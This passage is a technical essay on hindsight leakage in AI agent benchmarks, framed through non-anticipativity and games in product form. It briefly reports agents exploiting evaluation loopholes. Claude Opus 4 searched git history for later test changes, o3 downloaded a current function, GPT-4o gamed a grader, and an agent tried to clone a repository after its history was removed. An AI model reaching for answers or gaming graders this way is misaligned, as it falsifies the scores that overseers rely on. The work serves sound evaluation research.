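# Non-anticipativity as a test for hindsight leakage in AI agent benchmarks

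## Hindsight in agent benchmarks

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that researchers use to measure how well an AI system carries out work in several steps. Many of these benchmarks use past events. For example, the system may have to fix a bug that programmers fixed years ago, or put a probability on the outcome of an election that has already taken place. A score on such a benchmark is valid only if the system got no help from what happened afterwards. Such help is called hindsight leakage. In stochastic programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with planning under uncertainty, the condition that rules it out is called non-anticipativity. It requires a decision to be the same in any two scenarios that the decision maker cannot tell apart when making it. A scenario is one complete way the world could turn out, including both past and future.

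The condition failed in a run of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the model receives the project's code as it stood before each fix, together with the text that reported the problem. In late 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a search through the records of its own runs on this benchmark. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 searched the project's git log, the history of saved changes that comes with the code, for a string of digits connected with the tests for the bug it had to fix. It found a change dated 13 April 2019, later than the point to which the benchmark's builders had set the code back. The change altered tests for the behaviour that Opus 4 was supposed to correct, the formatting of small decimal numbers.

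CAISI found no run in which Opus 4 read the official fix, but OpenAI's o3 came close to doing so. It had internet access to install software packages, and used it to download the current version of the function it was meant to repair. A programmer working on either bug before it was fixed could not have done what either model did.

Both models were working as agents. A language model on its own turns text into text. In an agent, the model chooses an action, receives the result as more text, and repeats this until it chooses to stop. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, with a model that answers in a single step at the bottom of the scale. Most actions are tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or search the web. Software called the harness gives the agent its task, runs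 its tool calls and scores the result, so the model never accesses the disk or the network directly. The trajectory is the full record of a run's actions and results, in order. CAISI searched trajectories. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data are supposed to contain nothing.

Benchmark builders use past events because the answers are already known. Each of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench comes from a change that real maintainers accepted, and has tests that fail before the change and pass after it, so a machine can do the marking. Nobody can mark a forecast about next year until next year. Medicine is even more constrained. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) point out in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* that no one can examine a real patient a second time, so builders have to work from old records. But the answers that make marking easy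 also exist in the world, where the agent can find them.

Benchmarks usually grade code as pass or fail. Forecasts need a finer measure, and a common choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose an agent gives 70%, 60% and 20% to three events, and only the first happens. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, so the score is about 0.163. If the agent finds a report of the second outcome and lowers its 60% to 2%, that squared difference falls to 0.0004. This one leaked answer lowers the score to about 0.043, a reduction of almost three quarters.

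The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. This is normally useful, but an agent that has seen the result also does best by reporting that result, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether the agent forecast well or read the answer in a news article.

### What the term covers

Hindsight leakage occurs when an agent's action depends on information that the benchmark assumes the agent could not have had at decision time, the moment in the replayed history when the agent is supposed to act. For the decimal bug, decision time is before the repair.

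An agent can have access to an answer without its actions depending on it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) grades trajectories on a scale that includes cases between the two. A score of 0 means there is no sign that the agent could reach the answer. A score of 1 means the agent can reach something unintended, but of doubtful use. A score of 2 means it can reach or does reach plainly disallowed material, but not enough to pass the task. A score of 3 means it reads the answer and passes because of it. An unread solution file on the disk does not change the agent's actions, so it is not yet a leak by the definition above, although a sensible builder would delete it.

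*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) defines leakage more narrowly, as a system's access, while solving a task, to information that it would lack on a genuinely new one. CAISI's term "solution contamination" has a similar meaning. Both treat contamination of the training data as a separate problem. This distinction is useful for repairing a benchmark, because the remedies differ, but less useful for interpreting a score. A forecast that the model copied from memory is no better evidence of its foresight than one it copied from a web page, and the definition above covers both.

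In privacy research, "leakage" means that information reaches people who should not have it, whereas in hindsight leakage the agent receives information from a time it should know nothing about. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), for example, tests whether agents can finish harmless tasks without disclosing sensitive conclusions that emerge only when they combine the outputs of several tools. It reports a "leakage rate", which is easy to confuse with the "leakage rate" in *Glasseek* (2026), a work on web-searching agents, where the phrase means the share of trajectories in which the agent tries to reach material related to the benchmark.

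Gaming the grader differs from hindsight leakage because it needs no information from the future. CAISI gives the example of GPT-4o on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. The model was supposed to send a request built to trap a server in an infinite loop, but it sent an endless stream of random data instead. The server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success because it checked only for that effect. Both faults can occur in one run, as when an agent finds later tests in the project's history and then writes code that satisfies only those tests.

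Good inference from public evidence is harder to deal with because it can look exactly like a leak from the outside. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a rule for distinguishing them. It splits a forecaster's written reasoning into single claims and determines when each first became publicly knowable. A claim leaks if that date falls after the reference date, the paper's term for decision time. This works well on a rationale that quotes next month's earnings, but less well on a shrewd guess. If an agent writes in May that a minister will resign in June, nobody can confirm the claim until June, but the agent may have inferred it legitimately from May's newspapers. Taken literally, the rule would still flag it. A correct prediction is therefore not evidence of leakage, and a surprisingly good score is only a reason to investigate further.

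### The four channels

Later information can reach an agent through the task text, if someone wrote the question or case description after learning the outcome. It can also come through the environment and its tools, if files, version histories or package managers contain material from after decision time. Search can return pages written, edited or ranked after that time. If the training data run past decision time, the model may also have learned the outcome in training.

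Closing one channel may only lead the agent to use another. Poolside, which trains coding models, describes an example in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. After its engineers removed the local history from SWE-bench tasks, an agent tried to copy the whole project from GitHub and search the history there. Blocking GitHub's address was harder than it sounded. To limit leakage through web search, *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts a second language model between the agent and the web to remove any result that reveals the answer or is dated too late.

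Filtering an agent's tools does not remove hindsight from the task text, and one study suggests that such hindsight can raise scores. Zhu and colleagues drew on 27,489 emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and gave language models different versions of the same case. One version held roughly what the hospital knew when the patient arrived: the triage record, allergies and earlier illnesses. Another was a summary that a language model had written from the finished record, following the approach of an existing benchmark. A filter had removed summaries that stated the diagnosis. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 test cases. They were right 25.4% of the time with the arrival version, 39.7% with the model-written summary, and 45.3% with the history section of the discharge summary, the document that doctors write when a patient leaves.

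Diagnoses that slipped through the filter do not seem to explain the gap. When Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis terms from every version, accuracy fell for all of them, but the gap stayed the same. The most informative words for a simple text classifier included symptoms such as melena, black stools that are a sign of bleeding in the gut. The patient may have reported this symptom on arrival, or a note writer who already knew the diagnosis may have chosen to record it over other complaints. MIMIC-IV has no doctor's notes from the time of arrival, so the two cases can't be distinguished, and Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on hindsight.

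In the same audit, giving the diagnosis to five simulators, the programs that invent results for tests no one ran, had a negligible effect on how strongly their laboratory results pointed to the answer. Builders of clinical benchmarks worry most about simulators because these programs usually have access to the diagnosis. The richer case texts raised the scores of six interactive agents but barely changed their order. A benchmark's ranking of agents may therefore still be reliable despite this kind of leak, even where its accuracy figures are not.

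### Look-ahead bias and data leakage

In finance, hindsight leakage is called look-ahead bias. A backtest runs a trading strategy over past prices to see what it would have earned, and the result is unreliable if the simulated trader uses a figure that came out later. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) lists some of the less obvious ways this can happen, such as using a company's corrected accounts instead of the ones first published, or picking stocks from a list of firms that survived. Language models add another, because a model may have memorized what happened during the period. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

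Data mining met the same problem in its competitions, several of which ended in controversy around 2010. Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that a modeller could not legitimately use. To prevent it, they proposed a way of managing data, followed by a strict separation between learning and predicting. Claudia Perlich later explained leakage in the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Predictive Models on Random Data*, using an example from research at Amazon. Analysts wanted to use customers' purchases in other categories to predict who would buy jewellery. Their model ranked people who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. Customers entered the database only by buying something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewellery already.

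Perlich's solution was to timestamp every record and frame the task as predicting forward from a given date. Data Skeptic's *[MINI] Leakage* illustrates the rule with a time machine, which would be the best way to make a good prediction; anyone without one must keep future information out of their data. Perlich also explained that the usual safeguard, testing a model on held-out data, does not reveal the leakage because those data contain the same artefact.

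Leakage in this older sense doesn't always involve time. In another of Perlich's examples, patient numbers predicted breast cancer because they revealed which clinic had supplied the scan. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes any failure to keep training and test data apart, and reports leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The strictly temporal part of the definition has since become more exact. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predictions about changing networks, assigns every label two times: when the model must answer and when the label could first have been known.

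Agents add a difficulty that did not arise in most of this literature. In data mining, a person assembled the data the model learned from, and an auditor could in principle inspect every column. An agent gathers part of its own evidence while it works. That evidence depends on what the agent decides to look for, so no one can list it in advance.

Existing papers already contain several parts of a test for this situation. Kong and colleagues' "non-anticipativity condition" requires a trading decision to depend only on information available at the time, and they apply it to model weights, retrieval and tools. Xu and colleagues accept a forecast only if it is measurable with respect to the information available before decision time, meaning roughly that this information alone determines the forecast. Fonseca's definition, which compares two runs that share a past but not a future, comes closest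 to such a test. However, Fonseca's proofs cover only pipelines of code, and Fonseca warns that an agent can leak future information through its training data even when its code receives no information from after the decision time.

Games in product form are a mathematical framework for stating what each of several decision makers can know when acting, whatever the order in which they act. Using them to describe an agent together with its tools and harness appears to have no published precedent. Combining that description with the non-anticipativity constraint from stochastic programming and a two-run comparison of the whole agent, including its weights, also seems to be new. The underlying theories are well established, but their combination as a test for benchmarks is a proposal with no record of use yet.

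## The non-anticipativity constraint in stochastic programming

Stochastic programming often deals with plans that have several stages, where the decision maker learns something new between stages. A power company, for example, has to start its slow generators before it knows how much wind there will be. In *Scentree*, Pachón-García, Solà Vilalta and Heredia (2026) write such a process as an alternating chain of a first decision, an observation, a second decision that may depend on that observation, and so on. A plan gives an action for every stage under every possible course of events.

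### Scenario trees

Because events could usually unfold in infinitely many ways, modellers work with a finite approximation called a scenario tree. The root is the present, each fork is something the decision maker will learn, and each path from the root to a leaf is one scenario. A scenario's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path.

Chen and Liu (2021), in *A Distributed Algorithm for Multi-Scale Multi-Stage Stochastic Programs*, illustrate this with a tree of eight scenarios and four stages, which have one, two, five and eight nodes respectively. At the third stage, scenarios 2, 3 and 4 share a node, as do 6 and 7, while 1, 5 and 8 each have their own. A decision maker at the node shared by 6 and 7 knows everything that has happened so far, but cannot know which of the two scenarios is under way. Scenarios that share a node at a given time form a bundle.

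Pachón-García and colleagues call a list of possible histories a fan, and point out that it contains complete trajectories without showing, as a tree would, what information is available at each stage. If the data are prices or wind speeds, two sampled histories will hardly ever match exactly, so a fan taken literally would let the planner work out the entire future from the first observation. To turn the fan into a tree, their software groups similar histories and gives the members of each group the same values until they diverge. Non-anticipativity has little content until someone decides how similar two histories must be to count as the same.

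### What the constraint requires

Let x(t,w) be the decision at time t if w is the true scenario. The constraint is:

**If scenarios w and w′ agree up to time t, then x(t,w) = x(t,w′).**

*Multi-stage Stochastic Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow with Storage* (Grangereau, van Ackooij and Gaubert, 2021) uses this form for an electricity network with solar panels and batteries. Two scenarios are indistinguishable up to time t if their random data are the same up to and including t. The operator must then run the batteries the same way in both scenarios up to and including t.

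Rockafellar and Wets (1987), in *Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty*, call a plan "implementable" if it meets this condition, and "admissible" if it respects the problem's other limits, such as a budget, in every scenario. A modeller might let a plan exceed its budget in a few extreme scenarios, but cannot make similar exceptions to implementability, because nobody can carry out a plan that prescribes different actions for two situations they cannot tell apart.

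Conventions differ on whether information "up to time t" includes the observation at time t. Grangereau and colleagues count that observation as available to the decision at time t. In *Randomized Progressive Hedging methods for Multi-stage Stochastic Programming*, Bareilles, Laguel and colleagues (2020) number the stages so that a decision at stage t can use observations only up to t − 1. Either convention works, but mixing them can let a decision use hindsight. If a trading program places its order in the morning and the modeller files that day's closing price under the same t, the first convention would allow the order to depend on the close.

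Several decisions can also fall at the same moment, so the clock time does not always determine what information a decision may depend on. *Multi-timescale Stochastic Programming with Applications in Power Systems* (Zhang and Sen, 2025) describes a power system in which operators make decisions about slow generators every four hours, fast generators every hour and batteries every 15 minutes. At midnight all three decisions coincide. One interpretation is that they share the same information. Another is that the operators make them one after the other and can receive news in between. Zhang and Sen choose the first, but the constraint makes sense under both.

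### Filtration and measurability

Many authors express the constraint by requiring the decision at time t to be measurable with respect to what has been revealed by time t. For a finite tree, this is equivalent to the formula above.

An event is a set of scenarios, such as those where demand exceeds 15. At time t the decision maker can tell whether an event holds only if it consists of whole bundles. If it contains only some of the scenarios in a bundle, the decision maker can't yet tell. Let F(t) be the collection of all events that can be confirmed or ruled out at time t. As time passes, bundles split and F(t) grows. This growing sequence of collections is called a filtration, and it lists the yes-or-no questions about the world that can be answered by each stage.

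A decision at time t is measurable with respect to F(t) if, for every possible action a, the event "the plan takes action a at time t" belongs to F(t). If the constraint holds, all scenarios in a bundle get the same action, so each such event contains either all of a bundle or none of it, and therefore belongs to F(t). If the constraint fails, two scenarios in some bundle get different actions, a and b. The event "the plan takes action a at time t" then contains only part of that bundle, so it does not belong to F(t). Measurability therefore means that anyone who knows the plan and what has been revealed by time t can work out the action.

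Rockafellar and Wets prefer to talk about bundles when the number of scenarios is finite, because the vocabulary of measure theory makes simple ideas look difficult. They also remark that their results do not depend on information growing over time. If a decision maker forgets, bundles can merge again. The collections F(t) then do not form a filtration, but the constraint still applies to each decision separately. The information fields in the next section are collections of the same kind as F(t), one for each decision maker.

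### Two ways of writing a plan

In the nodal form, a plan has one decision for each node of the tree, which makes 16 decisions in Chen and Liu's example. Scenarios 6 and 7 pass through the same node at the third stage, so they share its decision. Non-anticipativity needs no separate equation, because a plan that uses hindsight cannot be written in this form.

In the explicit form, every scenario has its own copy of every decision. Eight scenarios with four stages make 32 copies, and equations set the copies that must agree equal to each other. The first stage needs seven equations, because all eight copies must be equal. The second stage has two nodes and needs six. The third needs three, two for scenarios 2, 3 and 4 and one for scenarios 6 and 7. The last stage needs none, because each scenario has its own node by then. These 16 equations leave 16 free decisions, the same number as in the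 nodal form.

*Challenges in stochastic programming* (Wets, 1996) uses the explicit form for a general linear model. Usually nothing random has happened before the first decision, so that decision has to be the same in every scenario. According to Wets, planners build these models mainly to find a first decision that will leave them in a good position almost whatever happens next.

The explicit form has more variables, but it makes violations measurable. Rockafellar and Wets replace each copy of a decision with the probability-weighted average over its bundle, then calculate the distance between the original plan and the averaged one. This distance is zero exactly when the original plan is implementable. *Team problems and stochastic programming* (2025) credits them with the idea of representing limits on information as linear constraints, which existing algorithms can handle efficiently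 if the problem is convex and has finitely many scenarios.

### An ordering problem

Suppose a shopkeeper has to order stock before knowing whether demand will be 10 or 20 units. The two are equally likely. A unit costs 6 and sells for 10, and unsold stock is worthless. An order of 10 sells out in either case and earns 10 × 4 = 40. Each unit beyond the tenth costs 6 and has an even chance of selling for 10, so on average it brings in 5 and loses 1. The best single order is therefore 10.

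A shopkeeper who knew demand in advance would order 10 or 20 to match it, and would earn 40 or 80.

| Plan | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 20 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always order 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always order 20 | −20 | 80 | 30 |
| Order exactly what will sell | 40 | 80 | 60 |

The difference between 60 and 40 is the expected value of perfect information. A shopkeeper who cares only about average profit should pay up to 20 for a forecast that is always right. This value can never be negative, because dropping the constraint keeps every plan that satisfies it and adds others, so the best result cannot get worse. Rockafellar and Wets prove the corresponding bound for costs.

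Any plan with an average profit above 40 must therefore use hindsight. Benchmarks built on real bugs or elections can't use the same test, because nobody knows the best score an agent could reach on them without hindsight.

The third plan in the table breaks the constraint. The two scenarios are identical up to the moment of ordering, because the shopkeeper has observed nothing yet, but the orders differ. A single run does not reveal the violation, because it contains only one of the two orders. If demand turns out to be 20, the record shows an order of 20 and a profit of 80, but a shopkeeper who always orders 20 would leave the same record without knowing the future. If demand turns out to be 10, the order is the same as in the best plan that satisfies the constraint.

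### Why solvers relax the constraint

Solvers often allow plans to use hindsight temporarily, because this makes large problems manageable. As Bareilles and colleagues note, a tree with two branches at every node has 2^(T−1) scenarios after T stages. Zhang and Sen calculate that a single day in 15-minute steps would take 96 stages. With two branches at each node, that would make about 4 × 10^28 scenarios. Practical models are much smaller, but many are still too large to solve in one piece. In the explicit form, only the non-anticipativity equations connect the scenarios. Without them, the problem splits into separate problems, each with a known future, that computers can solve in parallel.

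In *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation*, Şener, Kocuk and Yüksel (2026) planned the transition to clean heat and electricity for a university campus in Ankara, using a model with more than 10 million variables. They kept the non-anticipativity constraint for investments and relaxed it for day-to-day operation, such as charging the storage. At the end they restored it by solving a smaller problem, and proved a limit on how much this can add to the cost.

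Rockafellar and Wets relax the constraint for all decisions and restore it gradually, in a method they call progressive hedging. The solver first finds the best plan for each scenario separately and averages the decisions within each bundle. It then solves the scenarios again with two terms added to the objective. The first is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the average. The second is linear in the decisions, and the solver adjusts its coefficients after every round according to how far each scenario still deviates from the average. The solver repeats these steps until the decisions within each bundle agree.

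In the ordering problem, the separate solutions are orders of 10 and 20. Their average of 15 is implementable but earns only 35, so averaging the separate solutions is not enough to find the best implementable plan. With a penalty of half the squared distance, the next three rounds give orders of 10 and 19, then 13 and 14, then 12.5 for both. The orders now satisfy the constraint, but the average profit is only 37.5, and further rounds bring both orders towards 10. Rockafellar and Wets prove that the method converges for convex problems that have a solution with suitable prices. For problems with whole-number decisions, Bareilles and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic.

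### Prices for information

The prices per unit also settle, and their final values are Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the best result would change if one loosened a constraint slightly. In the ordering problem, the final price is 4 if demand is 20 and −4 if demand is 10.

Rockafellar and Wets interpret the multipliers as charges for changing a decision after the fact. Suppose the shopkeeper has ordered 10 units and demand turns out to be 20. Raising the order to 20 would increase the profit from 40 to 80, but the charge of 4 per unit would come to 40, so the shopkeeper would gain nothing. If demand turns out to be 10, the negative price means the shopkeeper receives 4 for each unit added and pays 4 for each unit removed. Adding a unit would still lose 2, because the unit costs 6 and would not sell. Removing a unit would cost 4 in charges and another 4 in lost profit.

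The two prices average zero, so changing both orders by the same amount, which requires no foresight, costs nothing on average. The foresighted plan is charged 40 half of the time, or 20 on average, which equals the value of perfect information in this problem. Rockafellar and Wets write that such prices "charge for hindsight everything it might be worth". In convex problems, the charge for a change of plan is always at least as large as the gain.

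Work on these prices goes back to the 1970s, and *Team problems and stochastic programming* calls them "shadow prices on information". *Convex duality in stochastic programming and mathematical finance* (2010) mentions an application to American options. The holder of an American option can exercise it on any date before it expires, but has to choose the date without knowing later prices. An analyst can simulate many price paths, choose the best date on each path with hindsight, and subtract a charge for the information. The average of the results is an upper bound on the option's value.

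Information about the future has no value if it does not change the decision. If the supplier could deliver no more than 10 units, the shopkeeper would order 10 in both scenarios, even knowing demand in advance. In the terms of the first section, the shopkeeper would have access to the answer, but no action would depend on it.

### From plans to observed behaviour

In optimisation, the modeller imposes non-anticipativity on a plan as a condition. The solver has the whole tree and every copy of every decision, and it returns a plan that satisfies the equations. An evaluator instead starts with an existing agent and wants to know whether its behaviour satisfies those equations.

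The nodal form can't be used for this check because it assumes non-anticipativity, which is what the evaluator wants to test. An agent may receive information that does not appear in the benchmark's tree, and may then act differently in two scenarios that are supposed to share a node. The evaluator therefore needs the explicit form, which has a separate copy of the action for each scenario. A benchmark that replays the past provides only one copy, because only one scenario occurred. The evaluator has to get a second copy by running the agent in another scenario with the same past and a different future, as in the two-run test.

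The comparison doesn't require knowing any probabilities or the best possible score. An agent that orders 3 units before low demand and 4 before high demand violates the constraint, provided the difference is not due to chance, even though it earns only 14 on average. An agent that always orders 20 units satisfies the constraint, although 20 is a poor order size.

A scenario tree that represents only outside events does not capture how an agent's earlier choices affect what it knows. In a tree like that of Grangereau and colleagues, the random data, such as sunshine, do not depend on how the operator uses the batteries. Agents, however, gather part of their own evidence, so what an agent knows at time t can differ between two runs because it made different choices earlier.

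## Information fields and games in product form

A model of an agent that gathers its own evidence has to treat actions, like prices or the weather, as things that someone may or may not observe. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published such a model in 1971, and *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) extended it from control problems to games.

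### Witsenhausen's model

The model has a set called Nature, which covers everything uncertain except decisions. Each element of this set is a state of Nature, such as the order of the deck in a card game. The model also has a set of decision makers, each of which acts exactly once. The literature calls them agents, but "decision maker" avoids confusion with AI agents.

Anyone who acts more than once counts as several decision makers. In *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*, Buchholtzer and De Lara (2025) give the example of an electricity producer who sets prices at the start of the year and a consumer who chooses how much to use each day. Their model has 366 decision makers, one for the producer and 365 for the consumer. The producer and the consumer are players, which are groups of decision makers with a common objective. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence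 Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) uses the same convention and notes that it works even for someone who remembers everything.

Each decision maker has a set of possible actions. A configuration is a state of Nature together with one action for every decision maker. The set of all configurations is the product of Nature and the action sets, hence the name "product form". With two states of Nature and two decision makers who have two actions each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations.

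Each decision maker also has an information field, the collection of events that it can confirm or rule out before acting. It resembles the F(t) of stochastic programming, but its events can concern other decision makers' actions as well as Nature. In a finite model, an information field amounts to a partition of the configurations into cells, and the decision maker knows only which cell contains the true configuration.

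### Constant on every cell

A strategy assigns an action to every configuration. It must be measurable with respect to the decision maker's information field, just as a plan in stochastic programming must be measurable with respect to F(t). *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) shows that in the finite case, a strategy is measurable exactly when it is constant on every cell of the field. The same argument applies to bundles of scenarios.

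Heymann and Lanctot (2024), in *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, write the condition with an information map, which assigns to every configuration what a decision maker observes in it. Two configurations are in the same cell if the map gives the same value for both. If X is the map, λ the strategy, and h and h′ are two configurations, the condition is:

**If X(h) = X(h′), then λ(h) = λ(h′).**

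Heymann and Lanctot call this the non-anticipativity constraint and, like Rockafellar and Wets, call strategies that satisfy it implementable. The formula for scenario trees is the special case in which the states of Nature are the scenarios and each stage has its own decision maker. Two configurations then belong to the same cell at stage t if their scenarios agree up to t, so a strategy that is constant on these cells makes the same decision at t in both scenarios. The new version is more general because h and h′ can also differ in a decision maker's action. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*, likewise describe measurability with respect to an information field as a generalisation of non-anticipativity.

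### Alice and Bob

The 2022 paper illustrates the model with two decision makers. Alice chooses top or bottom, and Bob chooses left or right. Without any uncertainty from Nature, there are four configurations.

In simultaneous play, neither player knows what the other does. Each has a single cell containing all four configurations, so each has only two strategies, both constant.

Suppose that Alice knows Bob's action, while Bob still knows nothing. Alice has two cells, one for left and one for right, and chooses an action for each, so she has four strategies. The model doesn't specify who acts first, but the information fields imply that Bob acts first. If Alice did, she would know an action that Bob had not yet taken, which Heymann and colleagues call "a sort of paradox".

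A third version adds a coin toss. Bob sees the coin, and Alice sees both the coin and Bob's action, so Bob again has to act first. Bob's information divides the eight configurations into two cells of four, and Alice's divides them into four cells of two.

Hindsight leakage reverses the order in which two agents act, which a replay makes possible. Let Alice be an AI agent that has to repair a bug, and Bob the programmer who repaired it in 2019. In the history that the benchmark replays, Alice acts before Bob, so her action cannot depend on his. But the run takes place years after Bob's repair, so if the repair reaches Alice, she can respond to it without paradox.

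### Playability and causality

In a game tree, following the branches from the root always leads to exactly one outcome, but product form does not guarantee this. An outcome in product form is a configuration in which every decision maker takes the action its strategy prescribes for that same configuration. A model is playable if, for every state of Nature and every choice of strategies, exactly one such configuration exists.

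Playability fails if Alice and Bob each know the other's action. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1. If each copies the other, there are two solutions, one where both choose 0 and one where both choose 1. If Alice copies Bob while Bob does the opposite of Alice, there is no solution. Playability also implies that nobody's information depends on their own action. Otherwise Alice could use the strategy "choose 0 if I choose 0, and 1 if I choose 1", and both actions would be consistent with it.

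A model is causal if the decision makers can be ordered so that nobody's information depends on the action of someone who comes later. This order may vary with the state of Nature and earlier actions. If one fixed order works in every case, the model is sequential. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) draws the same distinction between teams whose members act in a prescribed order and teams whose order depends on events.

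Witsenhausen proved that every causal model is playable, since one can work out the actions in sequence, but a playable model need not be causal. In an example that Heymann and colleagues present as a story, Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each must extend either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. When two hands touch, the third person hears a clap. Every combination of strategies has exactly one consistent outcome, but the game cannot start, because what each person hears depends on what the other two do.

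A benchmark run must happen in some order, so the clapping game does not arise in practice. But a benchmark has two orders, the order of the run and the order of the history it replays. The information fields that the benchmark declares should be causal in both. If the agent's actual information includes the later fix, the actual fields are causal only in the order of the run.

### Perfect recall

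A player has perfect recall if each of its decision makers knows everything that the player's earlier decision makers knew and did. Once a player can tell two configurations apart, or has acted differently in them, they must be in different cells from then on. If Alice and Bob are parts of the same player, that player has perfect recall in the versions where Alice sees Bob's action, but not when they act simultaneously.

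Sequentiality does not imply perfect recall. A sequential player knows at most what Nature and earlier actions determine, but may have forgotten most of it. Teams often lack perfect recall. Heymann and Lanctot discuss Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players cannot communicate freely. A single player representing the whole team would have to "forget" one member's private information whenever another member takes a turn.

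### Encoding a benchmark episode

We can apply this to one coding task in a benchmark by giving the state of Nature two parts, the past and the later fix. Each step of the AI agent is a separate decision maker, and together the steps form a player. The search service, the fix's author and the grader are also decision makers, even if some are only programs.

| Decision maker | Action | Declared information | What else may reach it |
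|---|---|---|---|
| Agent step | A command, a query or the final submission | The task text, the old code and the results of earlier steps | Later changes in the project's history, or the fix itself from memory |
| Search service | A list of results | The query and pages from before decision time | Pages that someone wrote or edited later |
| Author of the fix | Publishing the fix | The past and the later fix | Nothing relevant |
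| Grader | Pass or fail | The submission and the tests for the fix | Nothing relevant |

The fix appears both in the state of Nature and as an action of its author. It belongs to Nature because nothing the agent does can change it. It is also an action because it can reach the agent through a repository or a web page only if someone has published it, and that publication comes after decision time in the replayed history. The grader can legitimately know the fix because it acts after the agent has finished. If the grader sent test results back to the agent during the run, the agent's information field would have to include them.

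The declared information map gives each decision maker a declared field, and the actual information map gives it an actual field. Both fields are collections of events over the same set of configurations, so an evaluator can compare them directly. Buchholtzer and De Lara similarly give one decision maker two alternative fields, one with knowledge of Nature and one without, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

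### A case with two possible fixes

Suppose there are two possible pasts, which differ in the bug report, and two possible fixes, A and B, giving four states of Nature. The agent takes one step, submitting A or B. For simplicity, the author always publishes the fix that Nature specifies, and the grader accepts only that fix.

The declared field separates only the pasts, so it has two cells. The agent can read the project's later history, so the actual field also separates the fixes and has four cells. The table compares a strategy that relies on the bug report with one that submits whatever fix the project adopted.

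| Bug report | Later fix | Declared cell | Actual cell | Submission based on the report | Submission of the adopted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | A | A |
| 1 | B | 1 | 2 | A | B |
| 2 | A | 2 | 3 | B | A |
| 2 | B | 2 | 4 | B | B |

The strategy based on the report is constant within each declared cell. "Submit the adopted fix" varies within declared cell 1, where it submits A in one row and B in the other. It is constant within each actual cell, so the agent can carry it out, but only by using information that it should not have under the benchmark's assumptions.

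With two declared cells and two actions, there are 2² = 4 admissible strategies. With four actual cells there are 2⁴ = 16, so the leak makes 12 more available. If the four states are equally likely, each of the 4 admissible strategies passes half the time, whereas "submit the adopted fix" always passes. Real benchmarks don't allow this simple a calculation, because a bug report usually makes some fixes more likely than others.

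An agent with access to the later history may still choose one of the 4 admissible strategies. A leak therefore occurs only if the actual field separates cases that the declared field does not and the agent's action differs between those cases.

The actual field need not contain the whole declared field. If the harness cuts off an overlong bug report but leaves the later history on the disk, the agent has less information about the past than the declared field includes and more about the future, so neither field contains the other. The missing text makes the task harder, but the later history is still a leak.

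### Finding where a leak enters

Most agents take many steps and use tools. If the benchmark declares that the agent's last step may depend on any search results, the strategy "submit what the top result recommends" is constant on the declared cells of that step, since the same results always lead to the same submission. If the top result contains the adopted fix, the violation is in the search service, because its results differ between two configurations with the same query and the same old pages, which its declared field does not allow.

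Checking only the last step is therefore not enough. If everyone who influences the submission acts deterministically and keeps to a declared field that excludes the later fix and its publication, then two states of Nature with the same past but different fixes must lead to the same submission. The first decision maker in the run observes the same thing in both states, so it acts the same way. The next one then also observes the same thing and acts the same way, and so on up to the submission. If all the decision makers are deterministic and the submissions still differ, at least one of them must have used something outside its declared field, although the difference alone does not identify which.

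In the 2021 paper, Heymann and colleagues define the predecessors of a decision maker as the smallest group whose actions, together with the state of Nature, determine everything the decision maker observes. This definition helps trace the source of a leak, and it can also be restricted to a subset of configurations. Suppose an agent's copy of the project contains the later history, like the copy in which Claude Opus 4 found the change from 2019. The author of the fix is a predecessor of the agent's later steps in configurations where the agent searches the history at an early step, but not in those where it never searches. The same agent in the same environment can therefore have a leak in one run and none in another.

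The 2021 paper also treats an intervention as a change of information fields. When an evaluator deletes the later history, the field of the program that reads that history becomes coarser, meaning that it separates fewer configurations, while the set of configurations stays the same. Deleting the history repairs the benchmark only if no other channel reveals the fix. A model that learned the fix in training has it in its actual field at every step, even without tools.

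### What product form adds to a tree

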